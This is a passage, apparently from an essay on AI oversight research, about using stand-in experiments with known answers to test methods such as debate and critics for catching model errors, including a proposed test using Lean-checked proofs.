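Stand-ins are much cheaper than learning from real failures, and researchers can repeat them. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 physics problems cost about $116. Because they had the correct answers, Kenton and colleagues could train the same model with and without a critic and compare its accuracy. Chandna and colleagues reran an influential experiment and found that its software had cut off the text the model needed. A company that deploys a model after a mistaken safety assessment may not be able to repeat the decision.

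Stand-ins are especially useful for showing that a method fails. If people using a method cannot spot a model's errors on questions that specialists can answer, there is little reason to expect it to work when the errors are harder to see and nobody knows the answer. Recchia and colleagues found that twenty minutes of online research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Anyone who plans to rely on such research for harder questions would need to explain why it would work better there.

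A method that fails in the stand-in may still work in the real case, because the stand-in may not have tested it fairly. Debate did little to help some of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, but those judges may have lacked the ability that debate requires. Successes carry over to the real case less readily than failures. A method may have worked because participants could look something up or because the model's errors were obvious, and a more capable system could remove either advantage.

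Mathematics may allow a stand-in that does not need a human to grade the answers. Researchers could give mathematicians AI-written proofs that are too difficult for them to check reliably, and let them use debate, critics or any other method to decide which are sound. The researchers would then compare the mathematicians' decisions with the results from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, once an expert had confirmed that each formal statement matched the intended theorem. They would also need to include unsound proofs, perhaps from a model's failed attempts, because mathematicians who knew that every proof had passed could accept them all. This would test experts on reasoning beyond their own, which few existing stand-ins do. But it would test them only on arguments that are either valid or not, and an assessment of a model's safety is seldom so clear-cut.
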